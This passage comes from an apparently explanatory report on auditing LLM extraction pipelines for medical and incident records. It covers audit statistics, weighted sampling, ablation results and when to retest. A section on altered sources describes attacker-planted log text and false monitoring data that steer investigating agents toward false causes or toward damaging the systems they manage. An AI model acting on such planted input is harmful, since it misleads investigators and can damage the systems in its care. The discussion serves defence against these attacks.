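|---|---|---|---|
| Causes: catches 70%, 5% false alarms | 107 | 10.7 | 19 |
| Causes: catches 90%, 15% false alarms | 206 | 20.6 | 17 |
| Omissions: catches 40%, 6% false alarms | 111 | 7.4 | 96 |
| Omissions: catches 80%, 40% false alarms | 460 | 30.7 | 42 |

For causes, the stricter setting takes ten extra hours of review and leaves only two fewer errors. The model catches six more errors, but reviewers miss some of them and wrongly change three more correct entries. Spending those hours on slower reviews at the original setting would be better. If reviewers then corrected 95% of the errors they saw, 13 would remain.

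The stricter search for omissions is more worthwhile. It recovers another 54 facts in another 23 hours, or 26 minutes per fact, compared with 8 at the first setting. That is a good use of time if a missing fact could lead to a patient going home with the wrong drug, but probably not if it would delay an engineer by five minutes. The team has to choose a target, and conformal risk control can then find the setting that meets it.

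### Auditing a random sample

The batch calculation starts from a known number of errors, which a team working with real reports doesn't have. To estimate the errors that remain, the team has to draw a random sample from all final outputs, including those that no check flagged. The auditor should read each source in full, without seeing the earlier decisions.

Suppose an audit of 300 outputs finds six unsupported causes. The estimated error rate is 2%, and the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for percentages, runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. Omissions need a separate interval.

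An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random outputs contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a check of 300 outputs finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1%, compared with about 10% for a check of 30. In an audit by Fox and colleagues, a reviewer checked ten findings that their pipeline had discarded and judged none to be a real omission, but the 95% interval for the share of real omissions still reached 27.8%.

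This bound assumes that the auditor notices every error. If auditors catch only a share *c* of errors, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *c*). For example, a 1% bound rises to 1.5% if they catch two thirds. Having two people audit the same outputs independently helps estimate *c*.

At 24 minutes each, 300 audits take 120 hours, far more than the 18 hours of review in the example. A team could audit 25 outputs a week for 12 weeks, as long as the model, prompt and documents stay the same.

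Confidence intervals also leave out some uncertainty. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) examines an audit of synthetic care reports with 47 planted fabrications and 22 planted omissions. People had reviewed only 22 of the 47 reports, all from one group. The paper warns that its intervals don't account for non-random selection, annotator mistakes or errors that cluster in the same report. Many errors from one badly scanned file are weaker evidence about the whole collection than the same number from separate files.

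### Weighting the sample

A team can audit doubtful outputs more heavily if it then corrects for the uneven sampling. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) divides outputs into groups by the model's stated confidence, samples each group at random and weights the results by group size. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because it only determines the groups.

Masimov and colleagues used weights to estimate how many wrong claims their checker had accepted. They drew 300 accepted claims and gave them to a second model, which disputed 11. A physician then reviewed all 11, plus 89 of the other 289, without seeing the models' verdicts.

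| Group | Claims in the sample of 300 | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the second model | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Not disputed | 289 | 89 | 2 |

The unweighted error rate is 5/100, or 5%. The weighted rate is (11/300 × 3/11) + (289/300 × 2/89), or 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. According to the paper, the unweighted method would overstate the rate roughly threefold, but these counts give a factor of about 1.6. Disputed claims were wrong about 12 times as often as the others, so disagreement between models is a good way to choose which claims to review first.

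### Why auditing only flagged cases misleads

Auditing only the reviewed flags can overstate or understate the error rate. In the example batch, it would give 9.3% for causes, when the true rate is 1.9%, and 5.4% for omissions, when the true rate is 9.6%. Such an audit also can't measure what share of errors the checks catch, because it excludes the errors they missed.

The cardiology study shows how large the difference can be. It reports that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, but this counts only claims that the checker still refuted at the end. The physician's review implies that about 452 of the 14,274 claims the checker accepted were also wrong, or roughly one for every four answers. That estimate has a wide interval (95 to 963), but even the lower end is almost twice the 49 wrong claims counted in the 32 answers.

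A model's own confidence can't replace the audit. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested ways to decide when reviewers of patients' treatment histories could stop. The error estimated from the LLM's stated confidence fell to 5% among unreviewed patients only after people had reviewed 84% of all patients, 21 percentage points later than the actual error did. A calibrated estimate reached 5% after 56% had been reviewed, compared with 42% for the actual error. Both methods were too cautious, but the calibrated one wasted less of the reviewers' time.

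### Measured effects of combined pipelines

The clearest stage-by-stage results come from business documents. In *MADP*, Gosmar and Zenezini (2026) added parts to an extraction system one at a time and tested each version on 100 documents from a live invoice-processing deployment.

| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLM reading the PDF directly | 60.0% |
| Sorting by supplier and splitting pages added | 72.5% |
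| Conversion to structured text added | 90.0% |
| Fixed rules added | 92.5% |
| Human review added | 98.5% |

The rules removed a quarter of the errors that remained at that point, and human review removed four fifths of the rest. Preparing the documents before extraction reduced errors more than either. The paper defines accuracy as the share of documents with every field correct, but 92.5% of 100 documents isn't a whole number, so the figures must involve some averaging. Invoices also suit fixed rules unusually well, since a program can test whether the subtotal plus tax equals the total, and there is no such equation for a root cause.

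Other studies measure the effect of one check or of the whole pipeline. In *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025), removing a self-checking step from the prompt lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.86 for one field, symptom onset. *VADE* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes test tasks from professional documents. Four of 50 tasks from the pipeline had a defective reference answer, compared with 16 of 50 when a model wrote the tasks directly.

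The evidence is weaker for summaries. In *AgenticSum*, Piya and Beheshti (2026) added a repair step to a system that summarizes clinical notes and found that its summaries then shared more wording with the reference summaries, but shared wording doesn't measure errors. They also had 23 people compare the full system's summaries of just three notes with a plain LLM's, and most judged that the plain LLM's summaries contained more hallucinations. They acknowledge that the system doesn't address subtle omissions. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), experts judged 97 of 104 summaries clinically consistent, but without a comparison we can't tell what the fact-checking contributed.

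None of these studies removes the rules, the second model and the human review one at a time while counting omissions and unsupported causes separately. Riddell and colleagues note a similar gap in research on diagnosing software faults, where systems have many components and it is hard to tell what each one contributes.

Running checks in sequence can also overstate how much the first one contributes. In the example batch, the rules caught 20 unsupported causes. If the second model would have caught 18 of those anyway, removing the rules would let only two more errors past the automatic checks. A team can measure this by running every check on the same labelled outputs and counting the errors that only one check catches.

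### Sources that are wrong or incomplete

All of these checks compare the output with the source, so they would miss errors already in the source, such as the allergy entered in the wrong patient's record and the invented cause in a report that an engineer had signed. The checking prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* has a model judge claims only against a clinician's reference summary, without outside medical knowledge, so it can't reveal an error in that summary.

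When a source is incomplete, "not stated" may be the right entry, but the reader can't tell from it whether the cause is unknown or just missing from that document. More data doesn't always settle this. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), which tests whether recorded activity is enough to locate the origin of a failure in AI agents, points out that being able to observe a system doesn't guarantee that the records can explain its failure.

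### Sources that someone has altered

Someone may also deliberately alter a record to suggest a false cause. System logs are vulnerable because they often contain text that outsiders supply, such as the names of files they request. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns that an investigating model could adopt an attacker's account of events, and that readers might believe it because the rest of the report has good evidence. The paper lists this risk as identified but not yet mitigated. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which false monitoring data led AI agents to damage the systems they managed. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked the attacks without reducing normal performance.

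A second model may make the same mistake as the first. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) examined 19 false alarms, each raised by at least four models. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of programs, scripts or tasks in the logs. Nobody had planted those names to deceive the models, but the result suggests that a misleading name could fool several models at once.

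One defence is to record each source's provenance, meaning where it came from, who wrote it and who has changed it. A team can also store a cryptographic hash of each document, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The hash can reveal later tampering but not whether the original was true. For monitoring data, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the events sent with those that arrived, checking whether one source dominates the results, and looking for unauthorised changes to settings.

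The other defence is to check the report against independent evidence. For the support outage, a reviewer could use the load balancer's change history and measurements from a separate monitoring system. Two reports that copy the same log count as one piece of evidence. If the evidence conflicts with the report, the root-cause field should still give the cause stated in the report and attribute it to the report, with a separate note about the conflict.

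### When to test again

An audit applies only to the system and documents that it sampled. Four changes call for a new test:

- **A new model.** Four of the six models that Chu and colleagues tested had names without a version date, so a supplier could update one without changing its name. The pipeline in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) verifies which model is running before it begins.
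- **A new prompt.** Adding worked examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying the affected service in Amazon's reports from 90% to 68%, although it improved most other fields. DoorDash runs a set of tests after every prompt change and blocks prompts that fail.
- **A new document type.** With examples in the prompt, all six models found the right start time in at least 94% of Microsoft's incident reports, but in only 37% to 55% of Google's.
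- **A new source system.** Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers, note that software updates and configuration changes keep altering the format of logs. A new record system can have the same effect on medical notes.

The old and new versions should each process the same labelled documents several times, because results can vary even when nothing has changed. In the cardiology study, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the errors that the audit confirmed, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. A team that compared one run of each version could mistake this variation for an improvement. The team also has to restart its audit count after a change. If it audits 300 outputs without finding an error and then switches models, the 1% bound applies only to the old model, and the first 30 clean audits of the new model support a bound of only about 10%.
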